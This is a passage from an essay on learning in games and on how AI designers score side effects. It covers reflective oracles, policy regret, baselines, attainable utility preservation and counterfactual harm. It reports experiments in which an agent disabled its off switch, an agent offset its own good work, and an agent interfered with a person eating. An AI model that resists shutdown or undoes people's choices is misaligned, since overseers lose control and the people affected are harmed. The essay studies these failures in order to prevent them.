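6. B's tastes were fixed before the game began, and at any point there are only finitely many predictions that B could have reached. If tastes can vary continuously, the probability of an exact balance is zero.

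Foster and Young extend this to players who care about the future. The result is much harder to prove for such players because they might use elaborate and partly predictable strategies. Foster and Young start from a two-player game in which one player's gain is the other's loss, and in every equilibrium both players randomise over all their actions. They add a small random amount to each payoff, which then stays fixed, and tell each player only their own payoffs. The players are perfectly rational and learn only from each other's actions. If the random amounts are small enough, then for almost all payoffs it is certain that at least one player never learns to predict the other and that play never settles close to equilibrium.

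To learn to predict in this sense, a player only has to estimate how likely the opponent is to play heads, not guess which side the coin will show. The player can make occasional bad estimates, as long as the average squared error shrinks to zero. Even so, at least one player fails to meet this modest standard. The long-run frequencies of heads and tails can still match the equilibrium, so an outside observer might not notice the failure.

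The result relies heavily on strict rationality. If heads is worth a billionth of a penny more than tails, a perfectly rational player chooses heads every time. A player who tossed a coin whenever the options were nearly equal would lose almost nothing and be far easier to predict. The theorem therefore shows that perfect optimisation can make agents harder to predict, which is a difficulty for a theory on which every agent should optimise. It doesn't show that ordinary people or programs can't learn about each other.

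### An ideal agent among its equals

AIXI, the ideal learning agent described earlier, has an extreme form of the same problem. It considers every environment that a computer could simulate, but no computer could carry out AIXI's own calculations, so its hypotheses don't include an environment that contains a second AIXI. More generally, Leike and colleagues observe that a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than the environments it can learn about, and that two agents can't each be more powerful than the other.

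The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of policies that avoids this, so that when an agent spreads its credence over the whole class, its best policy also belongs to the class. Small examples are easy to find. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. When the game is repeated, one small class contains only policies of the form "cooperate until a certain round, or until the other player defects, and then defect for ever". Whatever credences a player has about these policies, one of them is a best response. But if we add "tit for tat", which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move, the best response is no longer in the class.

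Leike and colleagues solved the problem for a class that includes every policy a computer could follow. If two programs predict each other by simulation, the first simulates the second simulating the first, and neither ever finishes. To avoid this, Leike and colleagues replaced simulation with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that any program can consult. Each query contains a description of a program, an input and a number p, and tests whether the described program will output 1 on that input with a probability greater than p. The described program may itself consult the oracle, and may even be the program making the query.

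A reflective oracle can avoid paradox by answering at random when the probability in question is exactly p. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program is more likely to output 1 or 0, then outputs the opposite of the answer. Any definite answer would be false. If the oracle instead gives each answer half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time. That probability is exactly p, which is 1/2 here, so neither answer is false. The program and the oracle are in effect playing matching pennies at its equilibrium.

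Agents use the oracle to choose as well as to predict. Suppose an agent has two actions whose values, V(α) and V(β), lie between 0 and 1. It describes to the oracle a program that outputs 1 with probability (V(α) − V(β) + 1) ÷ 2, and asks whether that probability is greater than one half. The oracle answers yes if α is better and no if β is better. If they are equally good, the oracle may answer at random, so the agent may choose at random.

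These random choices seem to be the reason Nachbar's result doesn't apply. A neutral set that contains a randomising policy must also contain one that never randomises and picks from the same actions. But Leike and colleagues note that the optimal policies that never randomise are typically outside their class. There is no conflict with Foster and Young either, because the later proof for repeated games assumes payoffs that a computer could calculate, and a number drawn at random from a continuous range has zero probability of being calculable.

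### Learning the game as well as the players

Leike and colleagues also consider agents that don't know what game they are playing. Even a Bayesian agent with a grain of truth can then fail to learn, because experimenting may seem too risky. In their example, two agents play matching pennies. The matcher repeats the sequence heads, heads, tails, and the mismatcher always plays heads, so the matcher wins two rounds in three. The mismatcher could win every round by playing the opposite of the sequence. But if each agent starts out almost certain that departing from its routine will end all future rewards, both prefer the small, steady reward they already get, and neither finds out that its belief is false.

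Their remedy is Thompson sampling. The agent picks one of its hypotheses at random, in proportion to its probability, and acts for a while as though it were true, instead of averaging over all of them. This makes the agent experiment enough to learn. If all the agents do this, the probability that each is within any small margin of its best response approaches 1. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), contains the proofs.

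The agents still don't learn what would have happened in situations they never reach. Leike and colleagues think this is unavoidable when the environment is unknown. This gap in what the agents learn is a serious limitation for an agent trying to compare total consequences.

In 2016, Leike and colleagues also said that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applies immediately to Bayesian agents who know the game. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, say that the earlier paper didn't fully state or prove this. Leike and Taylor co-wrote both papers. The 2025 paper supplies the missing step by constructing a policy ζ within the class. For every policy π in the class, there is a positive number c such that ζ gives any sequence of actions at least c times the probability that π gives it. A player who uses ζ to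 predict an opponent therefore has a grain of truth whichever policy in the class the opponent follows. Kalai and Lehrer's theorem then applies, so two such players of matching pennies will eventually behave much as they would in an equilibrium. The players don't even have to know that their opponents are Bayesian, as the 2016 paper had claimed.

Wyeth and colleagues also use the oracle to construct an agent that has consistent beliefs about its own future behaviour. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) develops a theory of agents that treat themselves as part of the world they predict. Such an agent spreads its credence over possible universes. The resulting mixture has an environment part, which gives probabilities for what the agent will observe, and a policy part, which gives probabilities for what it will do.

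An agent of this kind could learn about others by learning about itself. If Whiff thinks Poof may be running the same program, evidence that Whiff will push is also evidence that Poof will. This might lead them both to push and get 10. But a causal decision theorist would object that Whiff's choice doesn't affect Poof's, as with the connecting pipe. And Regan's example in which exactly one of them should push would still be difficult for two identical programs.

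None of these agents could be built as described. Reflective oracles are only "limit computable", meaning a program can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answers, but nobody can tell when it has done so. The convergence theorems guarantee what happens in the long run but don't specify how long that is, so they don't help with a one-off decision, such as a city's choice to build a permanent reservoir.

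The agents also share an oracle. According to Wyeth and colleagues, the oracle selects one consistent set of beliefs about everyone's behaviour, and all the players know which one. The theory therefore assumes much of the coordination that Whiff and Poof lacked. If two companies developed their agents separately, the agents would not share an oracle.

### Regret when the opponent responds

Designers of practical learning algorithms usually aim for something more modest than equilibrium. They try to prove that an algorithm won't do much worse than it would have done by following some simple alternative, such as taking the same action in every round. The shortfall is called regret. (It is related to the regret rule for choosing without probabilities, but here it measures how well a learner has done over many rounds.)

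Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, argue that the usual definition makes little sense if the opponent reacts to the learner. Suppose the learner's actions are x₁, x₂ and so on, and its loss in round t is f_t(x₁, …, x_t), which can depend on everything it has done so far. For an alternative action y, the two definitions are:

- Ordinary regret: the sum over all rounds of f_t(x₁, …, x_t) − f_t(x₁, …, x_{t−1}, y)
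- Policy regret: the sum over all rounds of f_t(x₁, …, x_t) − f_t(y, …, y)

We choose the y that makes the regret largest, using expected values if the learner randomises. Ordinary regret compares the learner's result with what it would have got by playing y in every round if the opponent had still responded to the learner's actual actions. Policy regret compares it with what the learner would have got by playing y in every round if the opponent had responded to y. The two are equal if the opponent ignores the learner's past actions.

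Ordinary regret and policy regret can be very different. Suppose the town will never forgive the city for building a dam in the first year. If the city builds one then, it loses 1 in every later year whatever it does. Otherwise it loses nothing. An algorithm that knows nothing about the town builds in the first year with probability one half, so its expected loss over 101 years is 50. Its ordinary regret is zero, because after the first year the city always loses the same amount whether it builds or waits. But the city would have lost nothing if it had waited every year, so the algorithm's policy regret is 50.

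Arora and colleagues use a case like this to prove that no algorithm can keep its policy regret low against every opponent. Every algorithm must choose its first action before it has learned anything. If it chooses a particular action with probability p, an opponent who punishes that choice forever will cause a policy regret of about p times the number of rounds.

An opponent who models the learner can do similar damage without holding a grudge. The popular algorithm EXP3 gives each action a probability and adjusts it based on past results. An opponent could copy EXP3's calculations and assign each action a loss equal to its current probability. The probabilities then even out, so with ten actions EXP3 loses 0.1 in every round. If the learner had stuck to any single action, its average loss would have fallen towards zero.

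The prospects are much better if the opponent forgets. An opponent has memory m if the loss in each round depends only on the current action and the m actions before it. Arora and colleagues adapt an existing algorithm to such an opponent as follows:

1. Divide the rounds into blocks longer than m.
2. Let the algorithm choose one action for the whole block, and repeat it in every round.
3. At the end of the block, tell the algorithm only the average loss.

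After the first m rounds of a block, the opponent responds as it would if the learner had always played that block's action. Only those first m rounds still reflect earlier choices, and longer blocks make them a smaller share of the total. But longer blocks also give the learner fewer chances to learn, so an intermediate length is best. With that length and a fixed number of actions, policy regret grows roughly in proportion to T^(2/3), where T is the number of rounds. Leaving constants aside, this is about 100 over 1,000 rounds and 10,000 over a million, so the average regret per round falls from 0.1 to 0.01. The constants grow with m, but the learner doesn't need to be given m.

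*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) examines whether an algorithm with low policy regret must also have low ordinary regret. The prisoner's dilemma shows that it need not. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and that if only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. The opponent plays tit for tat, so each of its moves depends only on the previous round. A learner who always cooperates gets 3 per round, which is the best long-run average anyone can get against tit for tat, so its policy regret is low. But if we hold the opponent's moves fixed, defecting would have earned 4 per round, so the learner's ordinary regret is 1 per round.

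In this game, defecting earns 1 more than cooperating, whichever move the opponent makes in that round. An algorithm is usually judged to have learned well if its ordinary regret is low, which here requires it to cooperate in a vanishing share of rounds. Tit for tat responds by defecting almost all the time, so the learner earns about 1 per round when it could have earned 3.

Policy regret is the better standard, but it assumes there is a fact about how the opponent would have responded to a different sequence of actions. Arora and colleagues build this in by having the opponent fix its responses to every possible sequence in advance. If the town's choices are open, Prior would say there is no such fact, and the city would have to use the chances of each response instead. This is less of a problem in practice when the opponent has a short memory. The city can find out how the town treats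 a city that always waits by waiting for a few years, until the town has forgotten anything else the city did. If the town never forgets the opening year, the city has only one chance to see how the town responds to what it did that year.

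## How can an AI system's impact be scored when people react to it?

Policy regret compares what a learner got with what it would have got by acting differently. Designers of AI systems make a similar comparison when they try to prevent side effects, which are changes to the world that a task doesn't require. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) describe a robot that takes the shortest route across a room and may break a vase in its way, because nobody mentioned vases when setting its objective. Another robot has to break eggs to make an omelette. Designers can't list everything a robot should leave alone, and a ban on all irreversible changes would prevent the second robot from doing its task.

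Krakovna and colleagues instead subtract a penalty from the agent's reward. At each step, the agent receives

r(s_t, a_t) − β × d(s_{t+1}; s′_{t+1})

Here r is the reward for the task, s_{t+1} is the state of the world after the action, and s′_{t+1} is the baseline state we compare it with. The function d measures how much the two states differ, and β determines how much that difference matters. If the designers choose β well, the penalty for breaking the vase will outweigh the few seconds saved, but the penalty for breaking the eggs won't outweigh the reward for the omelette.

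If people react to the agent, the penalty depends on what they do after the action and on what they would do in the baseline, a scenario that usually doesn't occur.

### Four impacts of one reservoir

Suppose the city's planners use waiting as the baseline. The impact of building is then the value of what follows building minus the value of what would follow waiting, and it depends on the town's response pattern:

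| Town's response pattern | Impact of building |
|---|---|
| Always Share | 10 − 6 = +4 |
| Always Refuse | 2 − 4 = −2 |
| Share only after Build | 10 − 4 = +6 |
| Share only after Wait | 2 − 6 = −4 |

If the city builds and the town shares, the value of building is 10, but the impact could be +4 or +6. If the town refuses, the impact is either −4 or −2. Each case leaves two possible impacts because the town's vote determines only what follows building, and no later event will show what would have happened if the city had waited.

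In both cases we at least know whether building helped. If the city had waited, we often wouldn't know whether building would have helped, as we found when applying Moore's rule.

The planners can again use expected values instead. If the town has an even chance of sharing after either action, the expected impact of building is 6 − 5, or +1. But the actual impact is not +1 under any of the four patterns, and a penalty for side effects may need to be different for a small impact than for a large one that could be positive or negative.

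### Three baselines

The simplest baseline is the starting state, the world as it was when the agent began. This works well if only the agent changes anything. Otherwise the agent is also penalised for changes people make, so it has a reason to prevent them. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference. If the city's AI planner were scored on keeping the valley as it was in January, it would have a reason to stop the town from building a school there.

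The inaction baseline is the state the world would now be in if the agent had done nothing from the beginning. The town would have built its school anyway, so the planner is no longer penalised for it. But this baseline can encourage agents to undo their own good work. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' experiments, an agent gets a reward of 50 for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. If the agent had done nothing, the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counts as a continuing deviation from the baseline. With several versions of the penalty, the agent rescued the vase, collected the reward and put the vase back on the belt, which the researchers call offsetting.

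*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to prevent offsetting. This baseline is the state that would have resulted if the agent had acted as it did until the last step and then done nothing. Once the agent has rescued the vase, the baseline contains an intact vase, so the agent gains nothing by breaking it.

The stepwise baseline can miss delayed effects. Suppose the agent puts a vase on the belt and it breaks two steps later. By then the vase's position on the belt is part of the baseline, so the agent receives no penalty for the breakage. One fix is to run two simulations forward from the moment of the action. In one, the agent acts and then does nothing more, and in the other it does nothing at all. If the vase breaks only in the first simulation, the agent receives the penalty when it puts the vase on the belt. Both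 simulations have to predict other people's behaviour as well as the movement of the belt.

### Reachability and attainable utility

Besides a baseline, designers need a measure of how far the world has moved from it. If they measure how hard it would be to return to the baseline state, an agent that has broken one vase gets no further penalty for breaking ninety-nine more, because returning is already impossible.

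Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability to solve this. R(x; y) measures how easily the agent can get from state x to state y. It is 1 if the agent is already there, 0 if it can never get there, and usually somewhere in between if the journey takes time. The penalty is

d(s_t; s′_t) = (1 ÷ |S|) × Σ max(R(s′_t; s) − R(s_t; s), 0)

where |S| is the number of possible states and the sum covers every state s. For example, suppose there are ten possible states, and we ignore how long the agent takes to reach them. If three states are reachable from the baseline but not from the current state, the penalty is 0.3. Breaking a hundred vases rules out more states than breaking one, so it costs more.

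Turner and colleagues generalised this idea in a method called attainable utility preservation. Designers give the agent a list of auxiliary goals besides its task, and it pays for changing its own ability to achieve them. Let Q_i(s, a) be the total reward the agent can expect for goal i if it takes action a in state s and then pursues that goal as well as possible. Rewards further in the future count for less. If ∅ is the action of doing nothing, the formulas are:

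- Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|
- Scale(s) = Σ Q_i(s, ∅)
- Adjusted reward = R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) ÷ Scale(s)

R is the task reward, and λ plays the same role as β above. Dividing by Scale keeps the size of the penalty from depending on the units used to measure the auxiliary goals.

The auxiliary goals don't have to resemble anything the designers care about. Turner and colleagues generated them at random and tested the method in small grid worlds. They normally used thirty goals, but in one world five were enough to prevent an agent from getting a crate permanently stuck in a corner. They attribute this to many different goals depending on the same things, so an agent that keeps its options open for arbitrary goals is likely to keep them open for the one its designers should have specified.

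The penalty applies to increases in ability as well as decreases. If people are about to switch an agent off, disabling the switch greatly increases what it can achieve compared with doing nothing. When Turner and colleagues tested a version that counted only decreases, the agent disabled the switch.

Neither method needs a fact about what people would freely do, because each Q-value is already an average over possible futures. But averaging can hide large impacts. Suppose the only auxiliary goal is the value of the reservoir outcome, and the town has an even chance of sharing after either action. The penalty for building is then |6 − 5| = 1, although building changes the outcome by at least 2 under every response pattern in the table. If the chance of sharing were one third after either action, both expected values would be 4⅔ and the penalty would be 0.

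### The sushi belt

Krakovna and colleagues tested the effect of the baseline in a simulated sushi restaurant. A dish sits on a conveyor belt that moves one square each time the agent acts. If the dish reaches the end, a hungry person eats it. The agent gets a reward of 50 for reaching a goal, and avoiding the dish takes no longer than knocking it off the belt. Krakovna and colleagues scored behaviour from 0, for an agent that knocked the dish off, to 1, for one that left it alone, and averaged the results over 20 training runs.

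With no penalty, the agent scored 0.8. It had no reason to touch the dish or to avoid it. Adding a relative reachability or attainable utility penalty with the starting state as the baseline lowered the score to 0. The person's eating the dish is irreversible, so the agent could preserve more of the original possibilities by taking the dish away. With the inaction or stepwise inaction baseline, both penalties produced nearly perfect scores.

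Turner and colleagues found the same pattern in a world where a pallet moves towards a person. Their agent blocked the pallet when the baseline was the starting state, but not when it was either form of inaction.

These experiments give good evidence against the starting-state baseline, but much weaker evidence that the other baselines work when people are present, because the person in the restaurant has no choice to make. He eats the dish whenever it arrives, whatever the agent has done. Krakovna and colleagues could therefore find the inaction baseline by perfectly simulating what would happen if the agent stood still.

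A real customer might lose his appetite after watching a robot wander near his food, or take the dish earlier to keep it safe. Suppose he has a 90 per cent chance of eating the dish if the robot stays still and a 50 per cent chance if the robot walks past. If the robot walks past and he doesn't eat, we can't tell whether he would have eaten otherwise, only that walking past reduced his chance of eating by 40 percentage points.

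Turner and colleagues hoped that the stepwise baseline would allow for the responses of people in the agent's environment. It does in one respect, because the agent has no reason to reverse what people have already done. But this also means the agent is penalised for a harmful reaction only if the simulations predict it. Suppose the town resents the new reservoir and cancels an unrelated bus service a year later. If the planner's simulations don't include the cancellation, the planner isn't penalised for it when it builds the reservoir. By the following year, the cancellation is part of the new baseline, so the planner is never penalised for it.

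Doing nothing may also be far from neutral. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent driving along a winding road. The car would crash if the agent stopped steering, so an agent scored against doing nothing can spill coffee all over the car without a penalty. They suggest a better baseline, such as following the road, but say this is hard to define for tasks in general. People add to this difficulty because they respond to inaction too. If a robot that usually runs a town's pumps suddenly stopped, engineers would rush to restart it, so a baseline in which the robot does nothing and everyone else carries on as normal is very unlikely to happen.

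*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) offers a partial safeguard against poor predictions. It replaces the Q-values of attainable utility preservation with any scoring functions the designers choose, and adjusts λ as the system operates. It uses conformal methods, statistical techniques that control the error rate without a detailed model of what causes the errors. This provides guarantees about how often undesirable outcomes occur in the long run, which are useful if designers can recognise a bad outcome. But the penalty still depends on a baseline action, and a low rate of bad outcomes doesn't show which of them the agent caused.

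### Counting what other people can do

Relative reachability and attainable utility measure what the *agent* can still do. A robot that can climb ladders might put all the plates on a high shelf that it can still reach but the people who share its kitchen cannot.

Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022), in *Be Considerate*, measure the effect on other people's prospects instead. During its task, their agent receives its ordinary reward multiplied by a number α₁. When it finishes in state s′, it also receives γ × α₂ × F(s′). Here F measures how good that state is for others, α₂ determines how much the agent cares about them, and γ reduces the weight of later rewards. Since the agent may not know what other people want, it gives a probability P(V) to each of several value functions V, which specify how well someone could expect to do from each state. There are three versions of F:

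- The average: Σ P(V) × V(s′).
- The worst case: the lowest V(s′) among the value functions with a positive probability.
- The average without credit for improvements: Σ P(V) × min(V(s′), V(s₀)), where s₀ is the starting state.

An earlier version of *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) compares these in a world where several agents will want to play with a doll. With the average, the first agent leaves the doll close to most of the others. With the worst case, it puts the doll where the most distant agent has the shortest possible walk. With the third version, it leaves the doll where it was, because moving it would make things worse for one of the other agents.

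In the 2022 experiments, a robot takes ingredients from a shared fridge to make a salad. If it considers only its own task, it leaves the door open and spoils the food for the next cook. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also tested a method in which the robot imagines doing the next cook's task. With this method, the robot closed the fridge when it and the cook had the same abilities. But when their abilities differed, it sometimes failed to avoid side effects that it did avoid when it considered what the cook could do.

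The earlier version also includes an experiment in which two agents act at the same time. Each needs the only key to a factory in order to make a box, and loses 1 point for every step. With α₁ set to 1, the results depended on α₂ as follows:

| Weight on the other agent | First agent | Second agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 1/90 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Between 1/90 and 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
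| More than 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

An agent that cares very little about the other leaves with the key. Returning it would lower the agent's score by 1 point and raise the other's by 90, so the agent returns the key if it gives the other's score more than 1/90 of the weight it gives its own. If it cares more about the other agent than about itself, it lets the other use the key first, which lowers its own score by 8 points and raises the other's by 8.

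This improves on counting only the agent's own abilities and shows that a little consideration can prevent a lot of harm. But Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues deliberately treat other people as part of the environment. In their main model, the others follow fixed policies and act only after the agent has finished. They rightly argue that designers can't compel people to cooperate, but people who don't cooperate may still adapt.

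In the experiment with the key, the second agent is scripted to put the key back. A second agent that cared only about its own score could save a point by leaving with the key, as the selfish first agent did, and the considerate agent would then wait for ever. To decide how considerate to be, the considerate agent would have to predict how the other agent would respond to its consideration.

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also acknowledge that different people's rewards may be on different scales, so it isn't clear how to add them up. They add that an agent that expects a penalty for its effect on others can sometimes avoid the penalty by never finishing its task.

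People react to what they learn as well as to physical changes. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) defines harmful side effects by how they affect what other agents can do. *Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) considers effects on what others know and believe. For example, if you see someone pick up her car keys, you may infer that she is going out. The paper shows how to avoid harmful effects of this kind in certain cases, but describes the general problem as unsolved. In the reservoir case, a rumour that the city is about to build could change the town's plans even if the city then waits.

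### Whether people can adjust

*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) provides a way to represent these reactions. In its causal games, a diagram shows which events affect which others and how each agent's policy depends on the rules of the game and the other agents' policies. We can then ask what would happen if someone intervened to change part of the game.

If an intervention occurs before agents choose their policies and they know about it, they can adjust their policies in response. If it occurs afterwards, they keep the policies they had already chosen.

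In the main example, a worker decides whether to go to university, and a firm decides whether to hire the worker. Half of all workers are hard-working and half are lazy, but the firm knows only whether a worker has been to university. A job adds 5 to the worker's payoff. University subtracts 1 if the worker is hard-working and 2 if the worker is lazy. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard-working worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one and loses 1 by rejecting a hard-working one.

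Suppose the government makes everyone go to university. If the firm knows this, it can't infer anything about a worker's character from a degree, so its best policy is to hire everyone. Workers then get 5 minus an average cost of 1.5, or 3.5. If the firm doesn't know, the result depends on its existing policy towards graduates. For example, if nobody used to go to university and the firm's policy was to reject graduates, workers would pay for university and get no job, for an average of −1.5.

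The firm can see in either case that the worker went to university. The important difference is whether it can revise its policy for dealing with graduates. Similarly, the town will see the city's reservoir even if nobody explains why the city built it, but the town's response may depend on whether it regards the reservoir as an exception or as the first sign of a new policy.

People may also learn about some changes but not others. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) extends the theory to cases where each agent responds only to the interventions it can see. It defines four basic kinds of intervention and proves that combinations of them can represent any causal intervention in such a game.

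### Several equilibria, several scores

Even if everyone knows about an intervention and responds rationally, its impact may not be a single number. The university game has more than one kind of equilibrium, and workers do better in some than in others. Suppose the government introduces a lottery that sends half of all workers to university at random, and the firm knows about it. The firm again hires everyone, and workers get 5 − 0.75, or 4.25, on average. To find the impact, we have to subtract what they would have got without the lottery:

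| Equilibrium without the intervention | Worker's average | Impact of lottery | Impact of making everyone go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody goes to university | 5 | −0.75 | −1.5 |
| Half of the hard-working workers go | 4 | +0.25 | −0.5 |
| Everyone goes | 3.5 | +0.75 | 0 |

The lottery could therefore help workers or harm them by the same amount, depending on the baseline. This is similar to Whiff and Poof's problem with the two buttons, because the players' rationality doesn't determine which equilibrium they reach.

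Hammond and colleagues respond by giving a set of answers. We can then check whether a claim holds in every equilibrium, or find the highest and lowest possible values. For example, openly making everyone go to university doesn't benefit workers in this model, whichever equilibrium we start from. The same claim about the lottery doesn't hold in every equilibrium.

They also apply the method to home insurance in the United Kingdom, where companies attracted new customers with low prices and charged them more at renewal. The regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, proposed requiring companies to charge new and existing customers the same price. Hammond and colleagues modelled a market with two companies, using figures from 2013 to 2018. In the model, providing a policy costs a company £206, switching costs a customer £38, and 28 per cent of customers never switch.

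Before the change, both companies in the model charge new customers £206 and existing customers £244. Afterwards, the company with 60 per cent of the customers charges everyone £288, and the other charges everyone £250. The companies have less reason to compete for new customers, because they would have to offer the same low price to customers who never leave. Customers end up about £29 worse off on average, although the regulator had expected them to benefit. If switching also became free, both companies would charge £224, and customers would be £20 better off than before the change.

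The loss of £29 is the same in every equilibrium considered, but the effect on switching varies. Before the change, the proportion of customers who switch could be 0, 28.8, 43.2 or 72 per cent. Afterwards, it could be 0 or 43.2 per cent. The impact could therefore range from a fall of 72 percentage points to a rise of 43.2. Hammond and colleagues get a fall of 14.4 points by treating all the equilibria in each case as equally likely, but nothing in the model supports that assumption. They also acknowledge that the model is highly simplified. The model is better evidence that ignoring people's reactions can give the wrong answer than of what the regulator's proposal would do.

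### Scoring an action after the event

Suppose the city has built the reservoir and the town has shared. To find the impact of building, we have to ask what would have happened if the city had waited. Hammond and colleagues point out that an agent's policy isn't enough to answer questions like this. A policy gives the probability of each response in each situation, but infinitely many mechanisms could produce the same probabilities.

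Suppose the town's policy is to share with probability one half after either action. If a single hidden coin decides its vote and it shares on heads whatever the city does, it would have shared after Wait too, and the impact of building was +4. If it instead shares on heads after Build and on tails after Wait, the impact was +6. If it uses a separate coin for each situation, we can't infer from its vote after Build how it would have voted after Wait. The expected value of waiting is then still 5, so the expected impact is +5.

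Hammond and colleagues assume separate coins unless they have more information about the mechanism. This fits Prior's view fairly well, since he would let us use only the chance that the town would have shared after Wait. But someone who believes in basic facts about free choices would regard +5 as an estimate, since the true impact must be either +4 or +6.

If there are several equilibria, we also have to decide which one to use for the imagined case. Hammond and colleagues consider two principles. We could ignore the actual equilibrium and work out from the beginning what rational agents would have done. Or we could keep as many of the agents' actual policies as possible, much as Lewis keeps other things similar when he evaluates a counterfactual. They mostly use the first principle, which is simpler, though they admit it can throw away relevant information.

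### Impact and harm

Designers may care more about avoiding harm than about limiting impact in general. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) discusses an example in which Alice decides not to give Bob a set of golf clubs. Bob would have been better off with the clubs, so if we compare Alice's decision with every alternative open to her, she harmed him. It seems more natural to say she failed to benefit him. A measure of harm therefore needs a suitable baseline action, and choosing one is partly a moral question. If the city had promised to build the reservoir, for example, waiting might count as harming the town.

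Suppose waiting is the right baseline, and the harm of building is how much worse it makes things than waiting would, or zero if it makes them no worse. The harm is then 0 if the town would share after Build, 2 if it would always refuse, and 4 if it would share only after Wait.

*Expected* harm raises a difficulty that expected impact avoids. If the town has an even chance of sharing after either action, the results depend on how its two responses are connected:

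| Possible response patterns, all equally likely | Expected impact of building | Expected harm of building |
|---|---|---|
| Always Share, Always Refuse | +1 | 1 |
| All four patterns | +1 | 1.5 |
| Share only after Build, Share only after Wait | +1 | 2 |

No experiment could tell us which row is correct. Suppose a thousand identical towns each faced the choice, and their cities built in half the cases and waited in the rest. We could estimate how often towns share after each action, but we would never see the same town's response to both. The planners can say only that the expected harm is between 1 and 2.

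If Prior is right, there may be nothing further to know. An AI system's designer could then use the highest possible figure as a precaution, or penalise the chance of a bad outcome without deciding who would have escaped it. Both choices are reasonable, but they could lead to different decisions.

### One agent among many

Scoring one agent's impact is even harder when many agents contribute to an outcome. *Counterfactual harm* describes an officer who can swim out to save a drowning soldier. The officer stays on the bank, and a gunman shoots the soldier. If the officer had swum out, the first gunman would not have fired, but a second would have.

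If we hold fixed that the second gunman didn't fire, the officer could have saved the soldier, so we would blame the officer for the death. *Counterfactual harm* rejects this result because the soldier would have died either way, so the officer's decision did him no harm. This seems right if the second gunman was certain to fire. But if his choice was open, we need to consider the chance that he would have fired. If that chance was 0.7, the officer's decision to stay on the bank deprived the soldier of a 0.3 chance of surviving the gunmen.

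The same problem could arise with a large group of AI agents. Suppose a hundred agents can send requests to a town's water system, which will fail if at least sixty do, the same threshold as in Regan's project. If seventy send requests, each sender's impact is zero, although together they caused the entire failure. If exactly sixty do, each sender's impact is the whole loss, and adding up their scores would count the loss sixty times.

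The designers could score the whole group by comparing the failure with what would have happened if none of the agents had acted. This gives a sensible total but doesn't show which agents to correct. They could also test smaller groups, but a hundred agents form 2¹⁰⁰ possible groups (more than 10³⁰), which is too many to test one by one.

Expected impact is a better way to judge a single agent. Suppose an agent doesn't know how many others will send requests, and there is a 5 per cent chance that exactly fifty-nine of them will. If a sixtieth request would cause a failure with a value of −1,000, the agent's own request has an expected impact of −50. We can use this score even if seventy agents turn out to have sent requests and this one made no difference.

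The calculation assumes that the other agents would have behaved the same way if this one had held back. But if the agents exchange messages, some might have noticed and sent an extra request, while others might have followed its example and stopped. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* lets us specify which agents would have noticed, but we may not be able to infer from a record of their actual messages how they would have reacted. Two investigators with the same complete record could therefore give the agent different scores.

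## Should effects that depend on someone else's free choice be left out?

The two investigators would have less to disagree about if they scored each agent only for effects that didn't depend on anyone else's choice. A consequentialist could answer Prior the same way. If an action has no definite total because the total includes what other people freely do later, we could leave out the effects that depend on their choices and compare actions by the rest.

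### A new chain of causation

English criminal courts use a similar idea when they decide who caused a death. Under the doctrine of *novus actus interveniens* ("a new intervening act"), a person is normally not responsible for a result if someone else's free and deliberate act intervenes to bring it about. The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré gave the doctrine its best-known defence in their 1959 book *Causation in the Law*.

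In a leading case, Kennedy prepared a syringe of heroin and handed it to another man, who injected himself and died. A jury convicted Kennedy of manslaughter, but the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, overturned the conviction in 2007. LawTeacher's *R v Kennedy* describes the decision as still good law in 2026. According to *The Doctrine of Causation*, the case established that free, deliberate and informed conduct by the victim or a third party starts a new chain of causation.

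If Kennedy had refused to supply the syringe, the other man might well have lived. The decision is consistent with this, because the doctrine determines who should be held responsible for a death, not what would have happened otherwise.

Suppose we apply the doctrine to the reservoir anyway and count only what happens before the town votes. Build is then worth −3 and Wait is worth 0. We can rank them without any fact about the town, but Wait would still come out ahead if the town were almost certain to share. If we leave out bad effects that pass through other people's choices, we also have to leave out good ones. A city should then never build a library, since a library does no good until people freely choose to read in it. Nor could we count the protection bednets give children, since it depends on parents freely hanging them up.

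We could include only the effects that occur however the town votes. The city can then count on at least 2 from building and at least 4 from waiting. But this is the worst-case rule again, which ignores good results.

### Jim and the captain

Bernard Williams, in his half of *Utilitarianism for and against* (Smart and Williams, 1973), objected to consequentialism partly because it makes people responsible for what others do. He imagines that Jim arrives in a South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty innocent villagers as a warning to protesters. Because Jim is a guest, the captain offers to free nineteen of them if Jim shoots one himself. If Jim refuses, a soldier named Pedro will shoot all twenty.

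In another of Williams's cases, George, a chemist who badly needs work, could take a job in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. He opposes such weapons, but if he refuses the job, it will go to someone who will pursue the research with more enthusiasm.

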